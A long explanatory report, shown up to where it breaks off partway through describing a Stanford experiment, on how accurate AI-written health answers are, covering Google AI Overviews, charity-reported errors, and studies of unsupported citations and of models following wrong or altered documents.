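In principle, an AI Overview can fix the main weakness of a snippet. A language model can take the instruction to call an ambulance from one paragraph and the first-aid steps from another, then put them in a sensible order. It can also combine several pages, using one to fill in what another leaves out.

In *AI Overviews*, a post published soon after the launch, Google explains that a customized language model works with the search engine's ranking systems. Google says the feature is "built to only show information that is backed up by top web results" and therefore doesn't generally invent things. It attributes most errors to misread questions, misread nuances on web pages, or a lack of good information on the subject. It also reports that AI Overviews were "on par" with featured snippets for accuracy in its tests, but gives no figure for either. Given Birkun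 and Gautam's results, accuracy similar to that of featured snippets is not very reassuring for first aid.

Most of the errors at launch were failures to recognize jokes. Fortune (2024) describes one overview that recommended eating rocks, apparently based on a satirical article in The Onion, and another that suggested mixing glue into pizza sauce, which Google traced to forum content. A verbatim excerpt from either source would have been just as wrong. Google pointed out that the rocks overview "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question".

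Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes. It limited the use of satire and user-written content and refined the rules for when health questions trigger an overview. It also reported finding policy violations on fewer than one in seven million distinct queries that produced overviews. Because that figure covers only answers that broke Google's content rules, it does not measure how often overviews were wrong or incomplete.

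### The Guardian's investigation

In early January 2026, The Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving people misleading health information. Two of its main examples also appear in the PIF report, which drew on about 70 British health organizations and became public that month.

One AI Overview answered the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". People often get these results without an explanation, so they look the numbers up. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) reports that The Guardian found the overview gave "masses of numbers" with little context and did not account for the patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. In its entry in the Patient Information Forum report, the British Liver Trust says that the first summary was accurate only for adult men, and that the overview cited three American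 sources and one Indian source. The charity warned that because countries use different standards, the figures could differ from British normal ranges by a factor of up to ten.

The numbers may therefore have been correct for some patients and laboratories, but the overview didn't make clear which ones. A woman could compare her result with a range for men, decide that she was healthy and skip a follow-up appointment.

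Adding age and sex would not fully solve this problem. Lab Tests Online UK's *Liver Blood Tests* warns that patients with serious liver disease can have normal results. The opposite also happens, since about one healthy person in 20 falls outside the normal range on a blood test, according to British Liver Trust's *Getting your liver test results*. People usually get several liver measurements at once, which makes a false alarm more likely. If a panel had six independent measurements, the share of healthy people with at least one result outside the range would be

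1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

Real measurements in a panel are correlated, so the true figure will differ. But even a perfect copy of the right laboratory's range would not show whether a person's liver is healthy, which is probably what most people want to know.

The other example was advice to people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Pancreatic Cancer UK told PIF that this was "the exact opposite of recommendations", because many patients need such foods to maintain or gain weight. Anna Jewell, a director at the charity, said in Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* that someone who followed the advice might not take in enough calories and could become too weak for chemotherapy or surgery. A reader could at least ask whom the liver ranges were normal for, but nothing about the diet advice suggests a missing condition, and low-fat food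 sounds healthy.

### Removing answers one phrase at a time

On January 11, The Guardian reported that Google had removed the overviews for the question about liver blood tests and for a version with "function" in place of "blood". Two days later, Gizmodo found that both searches returned short excerpts from ordinary search results instead, so Google had in effect gone back to quoting for those two questions.

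Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that Google removed overviews only for the flagged phrases. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust found that "lft reference range" (LFT is short for liver function test) still brought up the same kind of summary. According to Attack of the Fanboy, that search and a similar one also stopped producing overviews within hours of the story. But on January 29, the British Liver Trust (2026) still warned that a differently worded question might produce a misleading overview.

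After the 2024 errors, Google had said that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one. From the outside, its removal of answers about liver tests looked like that kind of fix. People can ask about a liver test in many ways, and blocking one query doesn't correct the model's tendency to leave out whom a test range applies to. Google declined to comment on individual removals, and it may also have made broader changes that nobody outside the company could see.

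Google responded that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. It added that it works on broad improvements where overviews "miss some context".

This may well be true, but it is a weak defense because it only addresses the charge that the overviews were false or unsupported. The complaint about the liver ranges was mainly that they were incomplete and did not apply to many of the people reading them. A correct range for adult men from a reputable laboratory can still mislead a woman. Similarly, support from a good website would not help the diet advice much if the website was written for different patients.

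### Other mistakes the charities found

The rest of the Patient Information Forum report contains a wider range of errors:

- Mind, a mental health charity, found an overview that said mania lasts for a week. In fact, an episode must last at least a week to count as mania. Someone in the third week of an episode might conclude from the overview that it was something else.
- The MS Society found one that treated two forms of multiple sclerosis, primary progressive and secondary progressive, as stages of one illness. They are different diagnoses with different treatments.
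- The Migraine Trust found overviews that listed medicines not available in the UK, as well as American brand names for some that may be.
- The Lullaby Trust, which gives advice on safe sleep for babies, found a claim that it had worked with a company called Purflo on a baby bed. The charity says it never did.

The mania answer omitted only the words "at least", but the effect was large. The multiple sclerosis answer was false. The MS Society corrected the overview by publishing a web page that answered that exact question. This shows that better sources can improve a synthesis, but the charity had found the error by chance and does not consider this a sustainable way to fix such mistakes.

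These are selected examples, so they can't show how often overviews are wrong. The charities also have an interest in the matter, because more than six in ten reported less traffic to their websites since the overviews arrived, according to the British Liver Trust. That doesn't weaken their medical objections, but it is a reason to look for a systematic sample. One audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), found that 11% of the claims in overviews were unsupported. The next section covers such measurements.

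The charities and newspapers also don't identify a patient who came to harm, but this is only weak evidence that nobody did. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the platform and that users have no channel for reporting it. The man with bromide poisoning became a published case because he eventually told his doctors about ChatGPT, whereas a patient who misses a liver appointment after reading a search result may never mention it to anyone.

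### Changes later in 2026

In March 2026, KFF Health News reported in *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers* that Google had ended an AI feature separate from AI Overviews. Bonk (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* that a German court ruled in June that Google was liable for false answers in AI Overviews.

Meanwhile, Google has given synthesis a larger role. On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* describes a new AI search bar, in place by May, that gives people AI-written answers instead of links. *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October the "AI Overview" label was missing from some results on desktop, though not on phones. It is unclear whether this was deliberate. Snippets and overviews appear in the same place, so without the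 label a reader may not know whether the words came from a hospital or a model.

### Both kinds of answer on one page

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compares the two features. On April 8 and 9, 2025, the team ran 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care through Google from a New York address. Most were real search queries, and the rest were reworded versions. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of the questions and a featured snippet for 32.5%. Both appeared for 322 questions, about a fifth of the total.

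Three annotators compared those 322 pairs and judged 32.3% to be inconsistent. Flat contradictions, such as "safe" against "unsafe", made up 1.8% of all pairs. Another 18.7% had numbers that didn't match, and 11.8% differed in some other important way, such as in their conditions or the severity of a risk. These examples are condensed from the study:

| Question | AI Overview | Featured snippet |
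|---|---|---|
| Is lunch meat safe in pregnancy? | Generally safe, but heating it is recommended | Not safe |
| Is feta unsafe in pregnancy? | It can be | Listed among safe dairy foods |
| Can pregnant women eat ice cream? | Yes, if it is pasteurized and has no raw egg | Yes, like other sugary treats |
| Which side should pregnant women sleep on? | The left, for better blood flow | The left, with a warning that other positions carry a higher risk of stillbirth |

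Neither kind of answer was consistently more careful. The overview included safety conditions for ice cream that the snippet lacked, but only the snippet included the warning about sleeping positions. The right answer about feta depends on whether the milk was pasteurized, because feta from unpasteurized milk can carry *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause a miscarriage. A plain "safe" or "unsafe" therefore misleads some readers.

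The 32.3% figure is the share of pairs in which the two answers disagreed, not an error rate. Hu and colleagues did not judge which answer was right, and many of the mismatches were minor, such as whether baby acne clears up within a couple of weeks or may take months. Still, a parent who sees two different answers at the top of one page learns that at least one may be wrong, a warning that is missing when only one answer appears.

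Overviews were somewhat better by two other measures. The annotators rated 96.6% of them as highly relevant to the question, compared with 88.7% of snippets. Only about 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets advised consulting a health professional, though not every question about baby acne needs such advice, and the study sets no standard for how often it should appear. Sources were a weakness for both. Among the most frequently used websites, those of low or medium credibility accounted for nearly half of the citations.

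The researchers also found 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden in the code of the results pages. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. Google evidently filters out some of its worst answers but, judging by the liver ranges, this filtering is less effective against answers that are relevant and well sourced but incomplete.

Highlighting caused the same fault as in the seizure snippet, on a smaller scale. Google often highlights part of an answer, and the annotators found 40.7% of the pairs inconsistent when they compared only the highlighted text. For a question about eating brie in pregnancy, the answer included "should avoid", but the highlight began just after those words and covered only the description of the cheeses. A person skimming the page could miss the warning.

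When a snippet omits a heading or warning, readers can usually find it by following the link to the source page. Snippet text is also fairly stable, so an expert can review an excerpt and expect the next user to see the same words. AI Overviews often change their wording even when people repeat the same search, so an expert's approval of one version doesn't cover the next. The charities in the PIF report found it "virtually impossible" to get the same answer twice.

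A lost qualification is also harder to trace in an overview than in a quoted snippet. The reader has to find the sentence in one of several linked pages, then work out whether the model dropped "at least" or the page never had it. The Lullaby Trust checked its own website, Purflo's website and the rest of the web for the supposed collaboration, and found nothing. By contrast, anyone who doubted the seizure snippet only had to open the hospital's page and read the heading above the list.

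## Answers written from retrieved documents: unsupported claims and wrong doses

While the British charities collected bad AI Overviews one at a time, other researchers have measured how often answers written from documents go wrong by splitting them into single statements and checking each one. They have found that models sometimes make claims their sources don't support, and sometimes accurately repeat sources that are wrong. It is hard to fix both problems at once, because a model that sticks closely to its documents should make fewer unsupported claims but will also repeat more of the documents' errors.

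### Checking each statement against the sources

The best-known test for unsupported claims is SourceCheckup, an automated program that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, published in *Nature Communications*. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), explains the procedure in detail:

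1. GPT-4 reads a medical web page and writes a question that the page can answer. The pages came from the Mayo Clinic, from UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and from a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors.
2. The model under test answers the question and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into single medical statements. A sentence that gives the rate of a disease in men and in women, for example, becomes two statements.
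4. The program downloads the sources, and GPT-4 compares every statement with every source. Three statements and two sources make six pairs.

A statement counts as supported if any source in the answer supports it, even if the model cited that source for something else. This standard is generous, because a statement can pass even when the source linked beside it contains nothing relevant.

The results depend on GPT-4's judgment, so the team had three doctors check 284 of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. This level of agreement is good enough to rank models, but the exact percentages could be off by several points.

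The published version covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some contradicted them. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search had no support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

These two figures suggest that the unsupported statements cluster. In a sample that a doctor checked for the 2024 version, answers contained about 4.6 statements on average. If GPT-4o's answers were about that long, and each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, the share of fully supported answers would be

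0.7^4.6 ≈ 19%.

The actual share was a little over half. The estimate is rough because the sample came from other answers, but it gives readers reason to be more suspicious of an answer's other claims if one of its citations doesn't support the claim it is attached to.

SourceCheckup measures whether the cited sources support a statement, so the 30% is not an error rate, and some of the unsupported statements may be true. But a parent who can't find a dose on the linked page has no way to tell whether it is correct or made up.

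Web search did fix the cruder problem of made-up sources. In the 2024 tests, models without search often invented sources, and only 40% to 70% of the web addresses they gave worked. With search, the addresses were real. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. A working link shows only that the source exists.

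### Have newer assistants improved?

GPT-4o is now an old model, but a test from October 2025 included its successor. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four chat assistants, always with search on, on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 of them about health. Each assistant received every claim in six ways, three from a user checking the claim and three from a user who believed it.

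The team then asked two questions. Did the cited websites have a good reputation, according to a service that rates news media? And did the cited pages support what the assistant wrote? For the second question, a program picked out the most relevant parts of the cited pages and another model judged whether they supported each statement. These are the results for health:

| Assistant | Rated sources that were credible | Statements supported by the cited pages |
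|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| Perplexity | 91.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen Chat | 90.3% | 77.3% |

Qwen Chat cited no low-credibility health sites, yet almost a quarter of its health statements had no support in the pages it cited. A reader who sees only reputable sources listed therefore learns little about whether the answer follows them.

The share of unsupported statements was about 30% in SourceCheckup and between 11% and 23% in the table, but much of the drop probably comes from differences in questions and methods rather than from better models. GPT-4o appears in both studies, and its share here was about 15%. Questions about debunked claims are also easy to answer from the web because fact-checkers have already written articles about them, and about a quarter of the two OpenAI models' citations were to such articles. Within this study, GPT-5 did only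 slightly better than GPT-4o, and the difference could be due to chance.

GPT-5 cited better sources when it used its slower "thinking" mode. In health conversations, 95% of its rated sources were credible with the mode on and 75% with it off. But the model selected the mode automatically, in only 58 of 600 conversations, so those questions may have had better sources to begin with.

A test from September 2026 gives stronger evidence of improvement. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, together with the relevant sections of four American clinical guidelines. The models had to put a short exact quotation beside every claim, a method that a later section covers. A judge model then assessed whether each claim was supported, seeing only the question, the claim and its quotation. By this strict standard,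 GPT-5.4 fully supported 75.6% of its claims, and Claude Opus 5 only 37.1%.

Those numbers are worse than SourceCheckup's mostly because the quotations were too short. Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's claims had at least partial support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the fully supported share rose to 92.7% for GPT-5.4 and 85.1% for Claude Opus 5. Those shares are closer to SourceCheckup's, but about 7% of GPT-5.4's claims and 15% of Claude Opus 5's still lacked full support in text the model had just read.

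Newer models seem to stay closer to their sources, at least when given a few good ones. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may do better. But one claim in fourteen is still a high rate if the claim is a dose, and a partly supported claim can be wrong in the part that matters, such as the number or the age limit.

### Restricting the search to good websites

A model's answer can only be as accurate as the pages it finds, so a developer may gain more by controlling the search than by improving the writing. Masanneck and colleagues (2025) tested this in neurology in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, using 130 questions drawn from American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Half were factual, and half described a patient.

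The study tested three versions of Perplexity, a search engine that answers with a language model. Each version answered every question four times with the whole web available and four times with the search restricted to the academy's website and its journals' website. The study also tested OpenEvidence, a product for health professionals that searches only biomedical literature. Two neurologists, who didn't know which system had written which answer, rated all 3,640 answers.

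| System | Correct, open web | Correct, two sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar (basic) | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence scored 82%. The restriction helped the weakest model most, and bad sources also hurt that model most. When Sonar cited at least one news site, blog or general health portal, its odds of a better rating were half as high. The most capable version's ratings did not clearly depend on the type of source, perhaps because it was better at ignoring poor ones.

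For the two stronger versions, the restriction barely changed the share of plainly wrong answers. It mainly corrected "inaccurate" answers, which were partly incomplete or had small errors that could mislead. Questions about a described patient remained harder than questions about a fact.

The test somewhat favors the restriction, because the questions came from the same organization as the permitted websites. A developer who doesn't know the question in advance can't choose the two best sites for it. Masanneck and colleagues suggest a first step in which a program picks suitable sources for each question, but did not build one. About 11% of answers were still wrong or inaccurate in the best case, when the model could read almost only the academy's own publications.

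### When the page contains the wrong number

Even a good website may have an outdated page or a misprint. A model might catch such an error if it learned the correct figure in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether models do this.

The researchers wrote 1,294 questions on six topics, each with a page that contained the answer. The largest group, 249 questions, asked for drug doses and used pages from UpToDate. The researchers first gave a model each question without the page, to find out what it would answer from its training alone. They then supplied the page, followed by a series of altered copies. For doses, they multiplied the correct number by ten factors from 0.1 to 10, so the errors ranged from subtle to absurd.

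One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The page gave 30 mg. The model answered 20 mg without the page and corrected itself to 30 mg with it. When the researchers changed the page to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg. When they changed it to 3, 12 or 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg.

In this example, deferring to the page corrected the model's own mistake but also led it to accept a dose 50% too high. It rejected the tenfold overdose and the two figures that were less than half the correct dose. Across the study's six topics, models were less likely to adopt a false answer the further it was from the truth, and less likely when they were confident in their own answer. Moderate errors are also the kind that a nurse or parent is least likely to notice.

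The abstract reports that models dropped a correct answer for a wrong page "over 60% of the time". That is true of two of the six:

| Model | Adopted the page's error when its own answer was right | Used the page when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
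| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |

Claude Opus adopted errors about half as often as GPT-4o but accepted correct pages just as readily, so a model can resist incorrect pages without ignoring correct ones. These models are all from 2024, and the researchers planted far more errors than a normal search would find, so the percentages don't represent rates in everyday use.

### Replacing the treatment with a poison

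Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, went further and changed the treatment itself. They started with 203 questions that experts had already answered from the results of randomized trials, such as whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one drug as with another. Then they replaced the drug's name, in the question and throughout the trial reports, with one of four things:

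- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment for something else
- an ordinary object, such as a bowling ball
- a toxic or illegal substance, such as mustard gas or heroin

If an overdose of the substance could kill, the researchers added "toxic dose" to its name. The resulting dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 altered records. They tested nine models on it, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and let the models answer "uncertain".

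No model refused a question. Without the trial reports, the models were more likely to choose "uncertain" for the altered treatments, so they could evidently detect a problem. When given the reports, they mostly gave the answer that was correct for the original drug. Their written reasoning about toxic substances showed no sign of doubt in up to 80% of cases. Some models identified a problem but gave an innocent explanation for it, and one suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat, possibly absorbable material.

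The obvious fixes had little effect. Telling the models to be skeptical raised the share of "uncertain" answers only slightly, by less than 13 percentage points on average for any model when the researchers swapped the treatment. Telling them to act as an experienced clinician made no difference. The researchers also had another model flag dangerous evidence in advance for two small models, which still tended to follow it.

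The models' answers can reasonably be defended. The models were asked what the studies showed, so a faithful summary should report how much better or worse the patients on heroin did, according to the altered studies. It is also useful for a model to accept words it has never seen, because a drug approved after its training is as unfamiliar as "blirbex", and new drugs are one of the main reasons to retrieve documents.

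The models treated mustard gas much as they treated the made-up word. A pharmacist who read the same reports would accept an unfamiliar drug name but object to mustard gas. Mo and colleagues argue that current models barely distinguish surprising evidence they should accept from surprising evidence they should reject, and their results support this, at least for the models they tested.

### When two web pages disagree

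Real searches often return an ordinary page that recommends a useless remedy next to one that advises against it, and rarely return a trial of mustard gas. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in January 2026) used real web pages that contradict each other in this way.

The dataset contains 920 pairs of pages for 81 yes-or-no questions, such as "Can cell phones cause cancer?" In each pair, one page agrees with the scientific evidence and the other contradicts it. Experts had checked the answers and judged the pages for an earlier series of search-engine tests. The researchers then asked models the questions with no page, with either page alone, and with both pages in either order. The table shows how often four of the models were right:

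| Pages supplied | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Meditron3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Correct page | 97.5% | 95.5% | 91.1% | 70.0% |
| Wrong page | 64.5% | 42.3% | 60.8% | 37.8% |
| Correct page, then wrong page | 94.5% | 83.3% | 79.6% | 59.6% |
| Wrong page, then correct page | 81.1% | 78.8% | 79.8% | 54.4% |

The correct answer was "no" in 73.5% of the cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have been more accurate than any of the four models were when they saw only the wrong page. With the wrong page, GPT-4.1-mini lost almost half of the accuracy it had with no page.

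The order of the pages also mattered. With the same text, GPT-4o was right 94.5% of the time when the correct page came first and 81.1% when it came second. In a finished product, the search engine usually sets that order, and the user never sees it.

GPT-4o still did better here than in ClashEval. Although the researchers had told the models to answer from the page, GPT-4o contradicted wrong pages about two times in three and correct pages only 2.5% of the time. Perhaps it could recognize a page promoting a useless remedy by its tone and arguments, whereas a wrong dose looks just like a right one.

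Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra medical training, was misled by wrong pages much less than the original. But a medical version of Qwen2.5-7B was misled more than its original, answering 41.5% of questions correctly compared with 54.7%.

### Should a model obey its documents?

All of these experiments lead to the same dilemma for developers. A model that must always follow its documents will repeat their errors, but one that can overrule them will sometimes reject a correct document because of something false or out of date that it learned in training. For example, a model trained on pages from before 2006 might replace the current 165°F for chicken with the old 180°F.

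Wu, Wu and Zou tried both kinds of instruction on GPT-4. A strict prompt told it to "only respond with information presented in the context", and a loose one invited it to use reasonable judgment. With the loose prompt, the model followed the page less often, especially when it was confident of its own answer. They also tested a rule for GPT-4o that chose between the model's answer from memory and its answer from the page, keeping the one given with relatively more confidence. Wrong pages misled the model about two-thirds less often under this rule, but the model rejected correct pages roughly four times as often. Overall accuracy still rose from 61.5% to 75.4% because the test contained so many wrong pages. If most pages were correct, the same rule could lower accuracy.

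Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, put this point into a formula. Suppose that a system follows some fixed rule, such as "always trust the page", and that a share π of the pages it retrieves are right. Its average score is then

score = π × (score on right pages) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong pages).

The score here is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. In their tests with one model, methods that trusted the page scored between 64 and 72 on right pages and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. A method that relied more on memory scored 40 and −8. If we take 70 and −65 for the trusting method, the two are equally good when

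70π − 65(1 − π) = 40π − 8(1 − π), or π ≈ 0.66.

Trusting the retrieved page is better than relying on memory if more than about two-thirds of the pages are right, and worse if fewer are. This threshold comes from general-knowledge questions, so the one for medicine will differ. But the formula explains why always following the retrieved page makes sense for a system that searches a small library of current guidelines, and much less sense for one that searches the open web.

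Pham Van and Tran show that a model cannot tell whether to trust a page or its own memory by measuring how strongly the two disagree. A large disagreement is a sign that one of them is wrong, but it doesn't show which. On pages with a planted error, one existing method's measure of disagreement averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong.

For a dangerous question, though, detecting a conflict is valuable even if the system doesn't resolve it. The system can show both figures or tell the user to ask a pharmacist. Similarly, Pham Van and Tran's own system prompts the model to write down facts from memory, separately from the page's facts, and passes both versions to the program that writes the answer. A setting for π controls how much weight the system gives its pages. If neither answer is more likely than not to be right, the system doesn't choose between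 them.

When the model could answer correctly on its own but the page was wrong, an ordinary system gave the right answer only 8% of the time. The notes raised this to 67%, but they didn't help when the model couldn't answer correctly on its own. Under the rule that Kalai and colleagues consider, the 50% cutoff also corresponds to scoring a wrong answer only one point below no answer, so it would be far too low for a medicine dose.

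Recent models generally seem to follow the data they are given, even when it is false. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), models wrote texts from sets of facts, some true and some deliberately false. The main judge model rated the texts from false facts only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. Another judge found a gap three to four times as large, which is still small. These results are encouraging for faithfulness, but they also mean that a wrong figure in a document will probably reach the reader.

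### Five milliliters of paracetamol

A dose can be wrong for a child even if every number on the page is right and the model copies it accurately. Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, comes as a liquid for children in two standard strengths in Britain. Infant liquid has 120 mg in 5 ml, and "six plus" liquid, for children aged six and over, has 250 mg in 5 ml. The NHS's *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)* gives the doses in milliliters. Some of them appear below, with the amount of medicine worked out from the strength:

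| Child's age | Liquid | Dose | Paracetamol in the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 23 months | Infant | 5 ml | 120 mg |
| 4 to 5 years | Infant | 10 ml | 240 mg |
| 6 to 7 years | Six plus | 5 ml | 250 mg |
| 10 to 11 years | Six plus | 10 ml | 500 mg |

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give an 18-month-old, and the answer is "Give 5 ml, up to four times a day", with a link to the NHS page. The only bottle in the house is the older brother's, a liquid for children aged six and over. The child gets 250 mg per dose instead of 120 mg, or 1,000 mg instead of 480 mg over four doses.

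The same answer can also lead to an underdose. If the parent of a six-year-old follows it but has only infant liquid, the child gets less than half the intended dose. A similar mistake can happen at the sixth birthday, when the recommended volume drops from 10 ml to 5 ml because the liquid is stronger. A parent who buys the new bottle but keeps giving 10 ml doubles the dose.

None of the checks described above would reliably catch this. SourceCheckup would probably count "give 5 ml" as supported, because the NHS page contains that instruction for that age. Restricting the search to official websites wouldn't help, since the answer already comes from one. The model's memory wouldn't conflict with the page, because 5 ml is the right figure for infant liquid. The answer is faithful to the page, but it leaves out the strength and doesn't apply to the parent's bottle.

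The strength is easy to omit because the NHS page puts it in a heading, above a list that gives only ages and volumes. As with the seizure advice, a program that copies the list without the heading loses the information that makes it safe. *How and when to give your child paracetamol*, from Ireland's health service (HSE), avoids this by printing the amount of medicine beside each volume, with "5ml (120mg)" for the younger child and "5ml (250mg)" for the older one. A summary could still drop the amounts in brackets, but every line on the page has what is needed to tell the two strengths apart.

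Parents already make this mistake without AI. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Paracetamol use in infants and young children* lists the wrong strength of syrup among the reasons caregivers give for dosing errors. It also describes a review of 14 children who had acute liver failure associated with a paracetamol overdose, 12 of them under five. It is unclear how many of those cases involved the wrong syrup, and one double dose differs from repeated overdoses. But the NHS says parents should get medical advice after any extra dose because it can sometimes be dangerous.

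Outdated pages would add another risk. British regulators announced new paracetamol doses for children in 2011, according to *Paracetamol: updated dosing for children to be introduced*. The doses in an older table would look plausible, and ClashEval suggests that models are most likely to accept plausible numbers.

A safer answer needs only a few more words: "For an 18-month-old, give 5 ml of infant liquid marked 120mg/5ml. Wait at least 4 hours between doses and give no more than 4 in 24 hours. Don't use liquid marked 250mg/5ml." The parent can quickly check this against the label. The answer still leaves out some of the NHS's conditions, such as checking first if the child has a liver or kidney problem, so the link to the full page still matters. Alternatively, the system could ask what strength is printed on the bottle before it gives any number.

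If the parent has already given 5 ml from the wrong bottle, a dosing table is the wrong answer. The NHS tells parents who have given more than the packet allows to get help from its 111 service, and to phone if the child is under five.

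## A Stanford experiment comparing quoted, paraphrased and freely written answers

A system that copied the NHS paracetamol page word for word, including its headings, would keep the strength of the medicine next to the dose. But an answer made of quotations can be long and awkward to read, which is one reason developers have models rewrite their sources. In November 2024, Worledge and colleagues at Stanford published an experiment that measured this trade-off. They had the same model answer the same questions in several ways, from pure quotation to free writing, then paid people to rate and check the answers.

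They tested GPT-4 and the version of Gemini that Google offered in August and September 2024, so both models are now old. But the experiment has few rivals. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on answers that cite evidence, found that systems using direct quotes emerged only in 2024 and that very few studies had explored them. (Newer systems, such as *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), forbid the model to paraphrase at all, and the next section covers systems of this kind.)

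### When people prefer a search engine

The team first surveyed 200 people, split evenly among four generations from Gen Z to the baby boomers. It asked which tool they would use for a personal medical issue, filing taxes, a friendly game of trivia and explaining a complicated science topic to a niece in third grade. People who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, and chatbots for research-heavy tasks where less was at stake. They liked search engines for their reliability, the variety of sources and knowing where an answer comes from, and chatbots for convenience and personalized answers.

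Respondents could also choose a combination of the two, such as Perplexity, but the researchers left that option out of the comparison because few people had used such a tool. This makes the result dated, since someone who chooses Google for its sources may now see an AI Overview first.

### Five grades from quotation to free writing

Worledge and colleagues define five grades by how a sentence in the answer (*u*) relates to the set of quotes cited beside it (*Q*). *Q* ⇔ *u* means that the quotes and the sentence convey the same information. *Q* ⇒ *u* means that the sentence follows from the quotes but may convey less.

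The examples below answer the question "Can I give cough and cold medicines to children under 4?" The first describes the source passages, and the rest come from the sample answers that the researchers gave GPT-4 to imitate.

| Grade | Relation | What the system may change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | *u* is a single quote | Nothing | Whole passages on colds, including advice on rest and fluids |
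| Quoted | *Q* ⇔ *u*, with each quote inside *u* | It may add a few linking words outside the quotation marks | "These medicines should not be given to children under 4 years of age" |
| Paraphrased | *Q* ⇔ *u* | The wording, but not the information | Children under 4 "should not take OTC cold and cough medicines" |
| Entailed | *Q* ⇒ *u* | It may also cut, combine and draw conclusions | The FDA and drug makers "advise against" these medicines for children under 4 |
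| Abstractive | *Q* ⇒ the cited claims in *u* | It may also add claims without a source | The same advice, plus a warning not to give a child aspirin |

An extractive answer is a set of verbatim excerpts, and a quoted answer joins shorter excerpts together. A paraphrased answer synthesizes the sources and stays close to them, while an entailed answer is a looser synthesis that is still grounded in them. An abstractive answer also includes text the AI generates freely.

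An entailed answer only has to follow from the quotes, so it can omit a safety warning and still count as fully supported. In the sample answers about cough medicine, the paraphrased version keeps the advice to talk to a pediatrician first, but the entailed version omits it. For blisters, the source warns that white or yellow fluid may be a sign of infection and needs medical attention. The entailed version includes the advice to watch for pus but omits the advice to get medical help.

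Abstractive answers can fix such omissions, since the model may add what it learned in training. The aspirin warning is useful because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious condition, in children. But the sample abstractive answer about one type of migraine adds "anecdotal evidence" that triptans, a common migraine medicine, can make symptoms worse. The source passages only list triptans as something a doctor may prescribe. Neither addition has a source, so a reader can't easily tell which one to trust.

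### How the experiment worked

The researchers used 480 questions of four kinds:

- real Google searches
- Google searches with "Explain to a third-grader:" in front
- questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, such as whether the directors of two films come from the same country
- medical questions from consumers, with passages from articles on the health website WebMD.

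The medical questions came from a collection of about 25,000 question-answer pairs, according to *MedLogic-AQA* (2024). *Biomedical Question Answering* (2021) explains that many of the answers consist of several sentences from separate parts of a long article. A system that copied one passage would therefore often miss part of the answer.

The team produced the answers as follows:

1. For the two kinds of Google question, a program took the top 50 search results, cut the pages into passages of about 1,000 characters and kept the ten most relevant. For the other two kinds, the existing datasets supplied passages that were supposed to contain the answer.
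2. GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer from those passages ten times, and the team kept the version with the fewest words outside quotation marks. On average, 82% of the words were inside them.
3. GPT-4 turned the quoted answer into paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions. It saw only the quoted answer at this stage, not the passages.
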